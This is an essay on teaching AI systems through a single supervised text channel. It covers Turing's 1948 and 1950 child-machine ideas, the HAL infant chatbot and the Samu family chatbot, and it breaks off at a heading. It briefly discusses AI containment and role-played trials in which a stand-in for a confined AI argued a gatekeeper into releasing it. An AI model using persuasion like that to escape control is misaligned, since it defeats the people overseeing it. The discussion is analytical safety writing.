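# Raising an AI system through one supervised text channel: what it protects against and what it costs in learning

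## The idea and its origin in Turing's child machine

An AI system that learns gets much of its behaviour from the text it reads, the images it processes and the rewards that follow its actions. Some designers have therefore proposed that such a system should at first receive only written messages, from people it can recognise, who monitor everything that passes. It would get access to the internet and talk with strangers later. The approach is attractive partly because it keeps out material that could teach the system bad habits, and partly because a keyboard and a screen are much cheaper than a robot. The drawback is that the system never sees, touches or moves any of the things its lessons mention.

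The proposal combines three restrictions, and a designer could adopt any of them alone. The first restricts modality, the kind of input a system takes, so that the learner (an AI system whose behaviour is still forming) receives only text, through a single channel. The second is supervision by a caregiver, a known person who teaches the learner and watches what reaches it. The third is an input reserved for caregivers, so that the learner can tell them from strangers. Bátfai (2018), in *A disembodied developmental robotic agent called Samu Bátfai*, adopts all three for Samu, a family chatbot, and compares the arrangement to keeping small children off the internet unless an adult is there.

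A chatbot that anybody can type to has the single modality but neither of the other restrictions. A robot in a nursery, with cameras and a parent always in the room, has caregivers but takes in more than one modality. The full proposal postpones unsupervised exposure, which means learning from, or acting on, material that no caregiver has checked.

### Limiting what goes in, and limiting what comes out

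Writers on AI safety use "containment" for limits on what passes between an AI system and the world, and they mostly mean limits on the system's effects on the world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) counts as containment every measure that limits what an AI system can do to the world. The usual example is an Oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* describes as a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. These works address the danger of a very capable system with bad goals by leaving it few ways to act. This does not restrict what the system takes in, so an Oracle might have read every book in existence before anyone asks it a question.

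The supervised text channel instead tries to govern how a system's goals and habits form in the first place. In practice it also confines the system, since a machine that can only exchange text cannot drive a car or operate a robot arm. But the machine can still influence people through text. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes role-played trials in which a man stood in for the confined AI and often persuaded his gatekeeper to release him by argument alone.

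The same survey also counts incoming information as a hazard, because facts about the outside world could help a confined system find weaknesses in its confinement. The concern there is with a system that already wants to get out. In a supervised upbringing, caregivers check what the learner reads for a different reason, to keep it from acquiring bad aims or manners in the first place.

### How a machine learns from reward and from text

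How much a restriction on input can do depends on how the system learns. In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action and receives a number, the reward, which is high after good results and low or negative after bad ones. The learning rule makes actions that led to high reward more likely in future. More exactly, the system adjusts how it chooses actions to maximize the sum of its expected future rewards, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on. An action that brings a low or negative reward now can therefore still be the right one if it leads to enough reward later.

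A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns mainly by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and zero for 1. The program changes the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the penalty, then goes on to the next token. A model needs some grammar to predict what follows "she struck the match and it", and it does better if it has also learned something about matches.

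Developers first run this procedure on an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. They then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and they often add reinforcement learning. No one could read all the pretraining text, so a modern language model gets most of its upbringing with no caregiver present, however carefully its makers choose the fine-tuning examples.

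But the model learned what it knows about matches from other words. Grounding is the connection between a word and the things or experiences it stands for. A child who has burnt a finger has a grounding for "hot" that reading can't supply in the same way. People disagree about how much this matters for intelligence. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who first described a machine that people would bring up like a child, gave different answers within two years.

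### The 1948 report: a brain without a body

Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, the government institute where he had been designing a computer. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, considered the report a "schoolboy essay" and unfit for publication, according to *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013). The report was not published until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death.

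The report considers a full artificial body before a bodiless brain. Turing wrote that one could replace every part of a man with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. The result would be immense with the technology of the day, even if a stationary brain controlled the body from a distance. The machine would have to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Even then it would have no contact with food, sex, sport and much else that interests human beings. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impracticable. Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, records that his colleagues joked he was going to "infest the countryside" with a robot that lived on twigs and scrap iron.

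Turing gives danger half a sentence in this passage. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, a recent close reading of the report, say he rejected the body as slow and impractical, and his own words support this reading. The danger he mentioned was the physical one of a very large machine loose among people. He was not worried that it would learn something bad out there. Still, the later argument is present in outline, because the freedom that would let the machine learn would also make it dangerous.

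Turing proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain that had more or less no body, and at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. His proposal was therefore not limited to text. He listed five fields that might suit such a machine: games such as chess, bridge and poker; the learning of languages; translation; cryptography; and mathematics. He ranked them by how much contact with the outside world each would need. Games and cryptography needed the least. A chess machine, for example, needs only a way to distinguish positions on a special board and a way to announce its moves. Translation and mathematics were nearly as suitable, provided that the mathematics kept to branches that make little use of diagrams. Turing thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, because it is the most human, but he doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too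 much on sense organs and locomotion.

As of late 2026, machines do well in all five fields. Programs overtook the best human players of chess in the 1990s and of Go in the 2010s, and language models now converse and translate fluently. Codebreakers have relied on electronic machines since the Second World War. By 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry was solving geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Most people would start such a problem by drawing a figure, but AlphaGeometry works from a symbolic description, so Turing's warning about diagrams has not held up well.

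The success of today's leading models is weaker evidence against his doubt about language than it first appears. It is not a clean test of what text alone can teach, because developers also train these models on images. It is even weaker evidence about caregivers, because no caregiver checked what the models read as they learned.

### Pain, pleasure and a line that carries neither

Turing also tried to teach a machine himself, with pencil and paper. The machine, which he called a P-type machine, starts with an incomplete table of instructions, and the teacher's interventions complete it.

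The machine has a fixed number N of situations. In each one it performs some visible action and then settles on 0 or 1. From situation s, a 0 takes it to situation 2s mod N, and a 1 takes it to situation (2s + 1) mod N. A table lists the choice for each situation. Where an entry is missing, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random, records the choice as tentative and keeps to it from then on. The teacher judges the result through two inputs: pleasure, which makes all the tentative entries permanent, and pain, which erases them. The teacher can also set sense lines to 0 or 1, and these determine what happens in certain situations without any praise or blame.

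A blog post, *How AI looks like in 1948?*, works through a version of Turing's example with five situations. The machine shows the letter A in situations 1 and 4, B in situations 2 and 3, and C in situation 5. The post's author says that the table differs slightly from the printed one, but every step follows Turing's rule.

| Step | Situation | Letter shown | Choice, and where it comes from | Teacher |
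|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | B | 0, random, now tentative | |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1, random, now tentative | |
| 2 | 3 | B | 0, tentative entry | |
| 3 | 1 | A | 1, tentative entry | |
| 4 | 3 | B | 0, tentative entry | |
| 5 | 1 | A | 1, tentative entry | |
| 6 | 3 | B | 0, tentative entry | Pain |
| 7 | 1 | A | 0, random, now tentative | |
| 8 | 2 | B | 0, random, now tentative | |
| 9 | 4 | A | 1, from the sense line | Sense line at 1 |

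Two random choices put the machine in a loop between situations 3 and 1. Pain at step 6 erases both choices, so when the machine returns to situation 1 it chooses at random again, and this time it goes to situation 2 and then to situation 4. There the sense line determines the next situation. If the line is at 1, twice 4 plus 1 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the machine stays in situation 4 for as long as the teacher holds the line at 1. If the line is at 0, the sum is 8, the remainder is 3, and the machine returns to situation 3. The teacher can therefore steer the machine at this point without punishing it.

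The machine was alternating B and A before the punishment, and it keeps alternating them for three more steps, although by then it is following a different route. A teacher who saw only the output could not notice any change until step 10, when the machine shows a second A in a row. Watching the channel shows the teacher the machine's messages but not the state that produced them, even when the machine has only five situations and fits on a sheet of paper.

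Turing was disappointed with the results. His method, as Proudfoot describes it, included letting the machine run under continuous pain, and the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He also thought the procedure was too unlike the way people teach children. Rouly later built working versions in software and hardware, described in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*. In one experiment, 255 simulated mice with P-type controllers were put one after another into an enclosure where they had to find food by smell. Rouly compared them with 255 mice that could smell but not learn. None of the mice without learning survived the initial conditions. Most of the learning mice also failed, a few did slightly better, and three did so well that Rouly had to stop them for lack of time, after some 20,000 movements each, compared with an average of 2,870.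 These three had learned to stay near the food and not explore. Rouly calls the likeness between P-type machines and modern reinforcement learning "only qualitative", which seems right, because the P-type has no running estimate of future reward, just a list of choices that somebody confirms or cancels.

### The child machine of 1950 and its teacher

Two years after the report, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing explained why reward and punishment could be only a part of teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. A teacher with a keyboard can convey the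 first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", by typing it once. A pupil who had to work out its 33 characters, counting spaces, from yes-or-no answers would need at least 157 of them if 27 characters were equally likely in each place, though one who already knew some English would need fewer.

Turing wanted "unemotional" channels, alongside those for reward and punishment, to carry orders in a symbolic language. They resemble the text-only channel in later proposals, but he wanted them to speed up teaching, not for protection.

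Turing called the pupil a child machine. He thought writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take far too much work. At his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned it would take some sixty people fifty years. It might be easier to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's mind was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He attributed the adult mind to three things: its state at birth, its education, and other experience that would not be called education. Turing did not suggest shutting out that other experience, but a supervised upbringing would do so for a while, so that everything the machine learns in that time comes from a caregiver.

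By 1950 Turing was less worried about teaching a machine without a human body. The machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but he cited Helen Keller as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. He also guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He thought a billion binary digits, about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, should be enough to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man".

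In that game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Temtsin and Bartneck explain that typing also keeps the judge from relying on voice, appearance or anything else that has no bearing on intellect. That makes text a fair medium for testing a machine, but it does not show that text is sufficient for teaching one beforehand. Turing moves between these two questions without distinguishing them.

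Turing's account of the teacher comes closest to the later proposals. He imagined a child machine with a built-in system of logic and a store of propositions, each with a status such as "well-established fact" or "statement given by an authority". When the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, it records as a well-established fact that the teacher said so. It also holds, as another such fact, that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the order itself as well established, and because it is built to carry out any order with that status, it does the homework.

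This is an efficient way to teach the machine, but it depends on the label "teacher says" in the first step being accurate. If a stranger's message gets into the store under that label, the remaining steps still follow. Turing did not discuss this case, which hardly arises with one teacher and one machine in a room.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, identifies as a 1951 BBC broadcast, he proposed that a competent schoolmaster should have charge of the machine's education and should know nothing detailed about its workings. A mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state if it seemed to be going wrong, and ask the schoolmaster to repeat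 the lessons from there, but could take no part in the teaching. Gonçalves stresses that Turing pictured the educator and owner of such a machine as an individual person, never a large company or a state.

Turing told his radio audience in the same year that machines might come to outstrip people and take control. The one precaution he mentioned was turning off the power at strategic moments, which limits what the machine does rather than what it reads. He did not connect the choice of a machine's lessons with the chance of its becoming dangerous, though others later did.

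Turing left open whether the machine should learn without a body. On the last page of his 1950 paper, he suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess, or by buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He wrote that he did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

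## HAL, a program taught by one trainer through typed conversation

In 2000 an Israeli company, Artificial Intelligence NV, began a project that combined Turing's two suggestions. It would teach English to a program called HAL, after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as one teaches a child, but through a keyboard, with no sense organs and nothing to point at. In 2001 Treister-Goren and Hutchens announced in *Creating AI*, a paper for a robotics workshop, that HAL had passed the Turing test, the current name for Turing's imitation game, at the level of a fifteen-month-old infant.

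Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, ran the training department and talked to HAL every day. Jason Hutchens, the chief scientist, had won the 1996 Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots. Jack Dunietz, a technology entrepreneur, ran the company, which gave itself ten years to build a program that could pass the full test. The company's publicity, copied in *Ai Research* (2004), describes the premises, one of the largest mansions in Israel, as a "digital day care".

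Treister-Goren and Hutchens blamed the poor record of earlier conversational programs on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born equipped for grammar. Programmers influenced by him wrote grammatical rules and facts about the world directly into their systems. The company preferred the behaviourism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that people learn speech, like any other behaviour, through imitation, reward and gradual approximation to adult speech. HAL therefore started without a dictionary or a grammar. It had only the letters of the alphabet and a preference for reward over punishment, according to Reuters' *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult* (2001).

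The trainers judged HAL only by what went in and what came out. They reported its failures to the researchers, who then changed the program. This is close to the division of labour between schoolmaster and mechanic that Turing described on the radio.

### Two channels and two models

HAL had two inputs. The language channel carried ASCII characters (the standard computer codes for letters, digits and punctuation) in both directions. The reinforcement channel carried the trainer's rewards and punishments.

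HAL used two statistical models. The first predicted the next symbol from those before it, as a language model predicts the next token. Repeatedly sampling symbols from such a model produces text that only resembles English and has little to do with what anyone has just asked. The second model therefore tracked which outputs had earned reward. HAL chose replies by balancing how probable they were as language against how likely they were to please the trainer.

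### Building words out of characters

HAL began with single characters and no information about where words start or stop. It extended its alphabet by chunking, or joining two symbols that often occur together into a new one. For example, it might join "b" and "a" into "ba", then form "ball" in two more steps. Treister-Goren and Hutchens report that HAL could pick up half a dozen words from one page of dialogue this way.

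They kept the details of the learning algorithms secret. The nearest published method is Hutchens's own earlier work: in 1998 Hutchens and Alder, in *Finding Structure via Compression*, looked for word boundaries by measuring how uncertain a predictive model is at each point in a text. The surprise of a symbol with probability P is −log₂ P, a language model's training penalty measured in bits. The model's uncertainty, or entropy, is the average surprise it expects from the next symbol:

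H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w), summed over every symbol w in the alphabet.

H is close to zero after "Sherloc", where the next letter is almost certain, and jumps after the space that follows "Sherlock", where many letters are possible. Hutchens and Alder cut the text wherever H exceeded half of log₂ of the alphabet's size. For the 128 characters of standard ASCII, that threshold is 3.5 bits, the uncertainty of a choice among about eleven equally likely characters.

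They tried this on 3.5 megabytes of Sherlock Holmes stories and found 70,171 different chunks. They threw away the 66,821 that occurred ten times or fewer, and most of the remaining 3,350 were English words. When they removed the spaces and punctuation, the method still found "POLICE" and "HAVEBEEN", but fragments such as "REWAS" became as common as real words. In a separate test, adding 154 chunks to a model's alphabet improved its compression of new text by 6.2 percent. HAL's chunking differed in at least one way, since it always joined exactly two symbols.

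HAL also grouped symbols into equivalence classes, sets whose members can replace one another. For example, if HAL had often processed "give bunny the ball" but had seldom processed "block", it could put "ball" and "block" in one class and then predict "block" after "give bunny the" as well. Each class had exactly two members, but a class counted as a symbol and could join another class, so large groups formed quickly.

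Some new symbols helped in one place and did damage elsewhere. HAL could not detect this before forming them, so it needed a way to undo its decisions. This was easy because every chunk and class had two parts. HAL split the chunk in two, or replaced the class with the symbol the class had stood for.

### How the trainer corrected a reply

The trainer taught HAL in a window that looked like a chat program. If a reply was wrong, she backspaced over the bad characters and typed better ones. For example, if HAL produced "ball bunk" where she wanted "ball bunny", she would delete the "k" and type "ny". The screen would then show "ball bun" in blue for accepted, "k" in red for rejected and "ny" in green for added. HAL received reward for the blue part and punishment at the step from blue to red, where the reply went wrong. The green part was an example of what it should have produced.

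The trainer's edits gave HAL a much better signal than Turing gave his P-type machine, where pain erased every tentative choice, good or bad. A single edit showed exactly which characters were wrong and supplied the right answer. The trainer also never had to wait for HAL to guess a word, which avoided the trouble with "Casabianca".

HAL thus learned only through text, and its trainer decided everything it read. *Computer babbles like a baby* (Chen, 2001), a BBC News report, mentions bedtime stories such as *Peter Rabbit* and make-believe trips to the zoo. The trainer controlled HAL's rewards and punishments, but the published design includes no check on the trainer's identity, so anyone at her keyboard could have rewarded and punished HAL as she did.

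### The fifteen-month evaluation

The company measured HAL's progress with milestones from research on children, such as vocabulary and mean length of utterance (the average number of words or word parts in each thing a child says). A psycholinguist read an unedited transcript of HAL and its trainer and concluded that HAL conversed like a fifteen-month-old. She counted ten words in its output: mommy, ball, block, bunny, birdy, juice, daddy, dolly, hal and byebye. She judged that it understood about 60 words and put its mean length of utterance at 1.5.

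The figure of 60 words understood is the least reliable, because it is based on HAL's relevant replies to a trainer who had used at least 60 words. When the trainer typed "give me the ball" and HAL produced "ball", HAL could have reacted only to the last word, but this method counts all four as understood.

Treister-Goren and Hutchens call the psycholinguist "unsuspecting", yet they write that she knew HAL was a computer program. But Reuters reported that HAL had fooled child language experts into thinking it was a toddler, and Chen reported much the same. The paper describes one expert judging how mature HAL's language looked. She did not question HAL herself and had no child's transcript to compare with HAL's. A fairer trial would have mixed HAL's transcripts with those of real fifteen-month-olds, asked several specialists to tell them apart and counted the mistakes.

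Even that would not have been Turing's game, because infants cannot type. In *Re: Turing Test question*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (2001) objected that there is no such thing as an infant Turing test. He was replying to a journalist who had sent him the company's publicity. In his view, the only Turing test is the full one, in which a system must be able to do everything a person can do, for a lifetime if necessary. He still thought HAL was newsworthy as an early "toy" model.

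Infant-level conversation is also easy to imitate, because people don't expect a baby to stay on topic. Hutchens knew that judges can be lenient. He had written *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997), and a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, quotes his view that the imitation game "relies solely on the ability to fool people". By 2001 he and Treister-Goren held that the contest was flawed but the test itself was sound.

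The milestones are also weaker evidence about a machine than about a child. A child with a ten-word vocabulary can usually do much else, such as recognise faces and reach for things, so the word count indicates something about the child's overall development. The company used the same milestones to choose what to reward and then to grade the result, so HAL had ten words at least partly because its trainers were aiming for the vocabulary of a child that age. Treister-Goren and Hutchens themselves observed that a chatbot can produce sentences as long as a five-year-old's and use pronouns like a nine-month-old. Mean length of utterance, counted in words, gives HAL's "all all ball" the same score as "monkeys eat bananas". Chun, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, in *Beyond Length* (2026), criticise the measure even for children, because it ignores the conversation around each utterance.

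### "Book", "block" and a ball that did not exist

At one point the trainer offered a story and asked HAL to say "book". HAL produced "block", a word it already used. HAL had received only the characters b, o, o, k, and "block" has the same first and last letters, so a model that predicts characters could make this mistake from spelling alone. The psycholinguist explained the error by sound, saying that the two words sound alike to a child, who can easily miss the "l" between the "b" and the vowel. That is a good explanation of children's errors, but it could not apply to HAL, which had never heard a sound.

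The psycholinguist credited HAL with naming objects in its immediate environment, citing "ball" as its reply to "give me the ball" and "bunny" as its reply to "give bunny the ball". But HAL's environment contained only text. A parent can often tell whether a child understands such a request by what the child hands over. HAL couldn't hand over anything, and a program that repeated a noun from the trainer's sentence would have done equally well in both exchanges.

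For HAL, "ball" was at most a string that tended to occur near certain other strings and sometimes earned reward. Still, at the later, eighteen-month stage, HAL produced "ball now park" when the trainer suggested packing a bag, which reflects a real connection between balls and parks, at least in the stories it had read. In the Reuters report, Hutchens argued that people credit each other with intelligence without knowing how brains work, and should do the same for a machine that behaves as people do. But HAL behaved like a person only in typed text. It could test its guesses about characters and rewards but not any belief about balls, so it falls short of what the AI researcher Richard Sutton calls the verification principle, that an AI system can keep knowledge only so far as it can check that knowledge itself. Harnad's remedy was to make HAL a robot that could sense and move.

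### Eighteen months

The second published conversation shows HAL at what the company called eighteen months. When the trainer asks where daddy is, HAL produces "daddy gone", and after some talk of the park it produces "take car bye bye". The trainer says they need something to eat, and HAL produces "bananastory? night now". She repeats the sentence, and this time HAL produces "bananas". When she agrees to take some, it adds "monkeys eat bananas". Reuters reported that HAL had a vocabulary of 50 words at this stage and understood about 200.

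Treister-Goren and Hutchens regard the line about monkeys as a landmark, because HAL had taken it from an earlier conversation about a zoo and used it where it fitted. The line did fit, but a model that had stored the phrase would probably produce it soon after the word "bananas" even if it had no idea what a monkey was. Much of the conversation's coherence also comes from the trainer. When she offers a book and gets "juice mommy" in reply, she agrees to take some juice as well. Parents do this with toddlers, and it is probably good teaching, but it makes a transcript poor evidence of what the pupil understands.

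The trainer told Chen that she had tried to call HAL "it" but found this harder and harder as she became attached to the program. In a supervised upbringing, the caregiver is also the one who has to notice when something is wrong, and attachment could make her judge the program too leniently.

### Why the company chose text, and what became of HAL

The company chose the narrow channel because it wanted to pass a typed-conversation test and believed a program could learn language from text alone. Treister-Goren and Hutchens attribute that belief to Turing, but he doubted it in *Intelligent Machinery*, the 1948 report that is his only work in their reference list.

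Neither their paper nor Dunietz's interviews give safety as a reason for restricting HAL to text or to one trainer. Dunietz told Chen that machines like HAL had the same potential for danger as genetic engineering or nuclear power, and he told Reuters that they would be "pro-human" because they would think of themselves as human. He did not connect either remark with HAL's lessons. The company planned to replace the keyboard with speech recognition and hoped to sell simple versions as early as 2002, so it did not want to keep HAL from the public for long.

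Hutchens left in 2001, according to the 2010 blog post *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv*. In 2004 the company's website still said it would succeed within ten years. In *What does the computer say?*, published in the magazine *Galileo* in June 2010, Dunietz (spelled Donitz in the English translation) counted five generations of the program and tens of thousands of people who had talked to it online. Some had adopted private copies and spent hundreds of hours teaching them.

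The teaching method also changed, with the user now typing the reserved word "wrong" followed by a better reply. In one example, HAL learns to answer "My name is Reuven" with a greeting to Reuven, but then greets Shimon as Reuven. After one more correction, it gets a third name right the first time because it has formed a rule with a blank for the name. Corrections now arrived in the same stream of text as everything else. Donitz describes whoever is talking to the program as its instructor.

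He wrote that some users had chatted with HAL for five minutes or more without suspecting it was a machine, but that the work was "only at the beginning of the road". He was starting a new venture to put the technology on smartphones. HAL had not reached adult-level conversation in the ten years the company had allowed. Yudkowsky (2001), a writer on AI who saw the Reuters story on a mailing list, had given it no chance of passing the Turing test in that time unless the company changed its theory. He was right about the outcome, though he was guessing at a method that nobody outside the company could examine.

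The failure is weak evidence about whether text alone is enough, because HAL received so little text. A trainer typing forty words a minute for two hours every day would need more than four months to produce as much text as the Sherlock Holmes stories that Hutchens and Alder had used to find a few thousand chunks.

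## Samu, a family chatbot with one written channel

HAL's makers limited it to text because they wanted it to pass a typed test. Norbert Bátfai, a computer scientist at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, also had protection in mind when he began Samu in 2015. Samu belongs to developmental robotics, where researchers build machines that learn in stages, as children do. Those machines normally have bodies, but Samu is only a program. Its users reach it through a character terminal, a window that accepts and shows only typed characters.

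Bátfai gives two reasons for the single written channel. The scientific reason is that he can study the basic principles of development on their own, without having to handle pictures or sounds. The other, which he calls practical, is that caregivers can control and monitor a channel of characters very well. He expected this to become much more important. His only support for the practical reason is the comparison to small children on the internet.

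A text channel does make supervision easier. A parent can read a day's typed conversation in minutes, while a day of video from a robot's camera takes a day to watch. Samu also saves its conversations with caregivers as training files, so a parent could read a file before the program learned from it, though Bátfai does not propose this. He also does not say what harm supervision would prevent. A parent who sits beside a child online is mostly protecting the child, whereas supervising Samu would presumably protect other people from what it learned to say to them.

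Bátfai planned to teach Samu mainly at home, and the caregivers would include his three children, then aged seven and nine. This does not help the comparison, because by his own account children like them should not use the internet alone.

At a later stage, Samu would talk on the internet with other people and especially with robots of its own kind. Bátfai thought that exchanging knowledge among Samus was perhaps the most important possibility. Each Samu would then learn from text that nobody in its own family had checked. He gives no test for when a Samu is ready for this. Until then, it accepts whatever its caregivers tell it, as he says children aged two to four do, which is why the caregivers have their own input. Afterwards, it would have to judge new claims by its accumulated knowledge and experience. Because it has only ever read text, these would consist largely of what its caregivers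 typed. If the children had taught it something false about the moon, it would treat an astronomer's correct messages as errors.

### Is human communication only 7 percent verbal?

Bátfai admits that the single channel has a drawback: Samu cannot form associations between sights and sounds. He also concedes that a chatbot that works from words alone seems impossible at first glance, because human communication is "only 7 percent verbal", a figure he takes from a survey of developmental robotics. If the figure were right, a text-only channel would lose 93 percent of what people convey.

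The figure comes from the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, and it describes something much narrower. Mehrabian, in *Silent Messages*, gives this equation:

Total liking = 7% verbal liking + 38% vocal liking + 55% facial liking

Mehrabian combined two experiments from 1967. In one, listeners heard single words such as "dear" or "terrible" in different tones of voice. The other compared tone of voice with photographs of faces. Both measured how people judge a speaker's feelings, and Mehrabian warns that the equation applies only when the speaker is talking about feelings or attitudes.

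A parent can type that water boils at 100 degrees with very little lost, but typing may lose much of a parent's alarm or delight. Samu's design didn't use a caregiver's approval anyway, because its reward came from another source.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Bátfai originally planned for Samu to read a children's tale, generate a small two-dimensional game that acted it out, and earn points for how well the game matched the sentences. The game would have given Samu at least a toy world in which a character such as a mouse could act. Bátfai simplified the plan heavily to get a working prototype, which handles a sentence in four steps.

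First, a grammar program reduces the sentence to triplets of subject, predicate and object. "The little mouse has become a big lion" should give (mouse, become, lion), (mouse, is, little) and (lion, is, big). The prototype used a cruder rule that kept only (squirrel, become, visitor) from "A rare black squirrel has become a regular visitor to a suburban garden", so it discarded the squirrel's colour and the garden before learning began.

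Second, Samu writes its recent triplets as text, in the form "squirrel.become(visitor);", into a 256 by 256 pixel picture. Bátfai calls this picture a mental image, though it contains the word "squirrel" and nothing that looks like a squirrel.

Third, Samu chooses a prediction. Each known triplet has its own small neural network, which takes in the 65,536 pixels and estimates how much reward will follow if Samu predicts that triplet now. Samu generally picks the triplet with the highest estimate, with some allowance for predictions it has seldom tried.

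Fourth, the next sentence arrives and Samu scores its guess. In the first experiment the reward was 3c − 1.5, where c is the fraction of the triplet's three parts that Samu got right. A perfect guess earned 1.5 and a completely wrong one −1.5. Samu then corrects its estimate by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the picture before the guess, a is the guess, r is the reward and s′ is the new picture. The maximum runs over every prediction b that Samu could make next. γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the network for (sky, is, blue) gave 0.2, the guess was right (r = 1.5), and the best estimate in the new picture is 0.5. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the bracket is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.7, so the new value is 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05. The program adjusts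 that one network to bring its output closer to 1.05.

Samu's caregivers can't punish a bad reply as HAL's trainer could, because the reward depends only on whether Samu's guess matched the text. If one of the children types an insult, Samu gets the same reward for predicting it as it would for predicting a prayer. The caregivers can influence Samu only through what they type, so this design depends heavily on controlling the channel.

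### Seven sentences and a Gospel

The first test used seven unconnected sentences, including "The sky is blue" and "I love Samu". Samu read them over and over, predicting each one from the ones before it. A version that kept its estimates in a simple table learned the whole sequence after about sixty readings, and the version with neural networks learned it too. Bátfai then tried a ten-line self-introduction, with exchanges such as "Where do you live" and "I live in Debrecen". Samu also learned this, in a run of a couple of hours on an ordinary PC.

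For a larger text he chose the Gospel of Matthew in a translation that uses only 850 different words. His grammar rule extracted about 700 triplets from it, such as "son was Hezron" and "sons were and", which he concedes would make no sense to a human reader. Samu learned very slowly, if at all, when he gave it the whole list at once. He then started with seven triplets, adding the next seven each time Samu had learned the ones it had. After 18 rounds Samu had learned the first 126. It was also forgetting old triplets as it learned new ones, a common problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting.

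The best version added a dictionary tree, a structure from file compression that records which triplets have followed which. After "son was Ram", for example, Samu had to choose only among triplets that had followed it before. This version learned 392 of 704 triplets in 56 rounds. It also used a different variant of Q-learning and altered the mental images between steps, so the tree may not explain all of the improvement.

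In each of these tests, Samu recited a text it had already read many times. Bátfai reports no test on new text, and the design gives little reason to expect Samu to succeed at one. A language model uses the same internal numbers for every word, so what it learns about mice can improve its predictions about rats. Samu has a separate network for each triple, so training the one for (mouse, eat, cheese) does not change the one for (rat, eat, cheese).

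Separate networks also take up an enormous amount of memory. Bátfai estimated that a Samu at the level of a two-year-old would need some 2,000 words. Taking just 700 subjects, 300 predicates and 700 objects, he got

700 × 300 × 700 = 147,000,000 possible triplets,

each with its own network of about 40 megabytes. (A network with 65,536 inputs and 80 units in its middle layer has about 5.2 million connections, and 8 bytes for each comes to 42 million bytes.) The total is 5.88 billion megabytes, or nearly six thousand disks of one terabyte each, for the vocabulary of a toddler.

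He was right to call this the worst case. A later version replaced the picture with 800 character positions and the 80 middle units with 32, which cut each network to about 0.2 megabytes and the total to about 30 terabytes. Most combinations would also never come up, because people rarely have reason to say things like "the honey ate the bear". But every triplet Samu did meet would still need a network and enough repetitions to train it, and the repetitions may have been harder for a family to supply.

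### Still before birth

Bátfai described Samu as a child in the prenatal stage, who would learn in the family circle once born. In *Theoretical Robopsychology* the next year, Bátfai (2016) called the family chatbot "only an utopian idea" for the moment. *Robopsychology Manifesto* (Bátfai and Besenczi, 2017) still had "prenatal" in its subtitle and left the child's development after birth to a future paper. The family teaching had not begun, and none of the three papers measures any safety benefit or compares a Samu that learned from checked text with one that learned from unchecked text.

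The project had meanwhile turned to "mental organs", Bátfai and Besenczi's term for small learning programs that a later Samu could use for particular tasks. In a typical one, each cell of a grid has its own copy of Samu's learning engine and predicts what the matching cell of an input grid will do next. These grids learned the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The neural-network version had trouble until the researchers made the program count the living neighbours first, which reduced its nine inputs to two. They acknowledge that this help came from their own understanding of the game.

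One of these projects, SamuCam, used a smartphone as a webcam to learn faces. It learned new faces well but had trouble recognising earlier ones. Another project was meant to prepare for experiments with sound. Within two years, the researchers were working on inputs beyond the single written channel. They also hoped to install Samu in self-driving cars as a companion for passengers.

They still defended the idea of a mind without a body. They point out that in robot football, it is an achievement for a humanoid just to kick the ball, while simulated teams play an almost realistic game. They conclude that researchers can develop the mind separately and give it a body later. But a simulated footballer does have a body of a kind, since it runs, kicks and finds out where the ball went. Samu did nothing like this when it read the Gospel of Matthew.

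### Stoytchev's five principles

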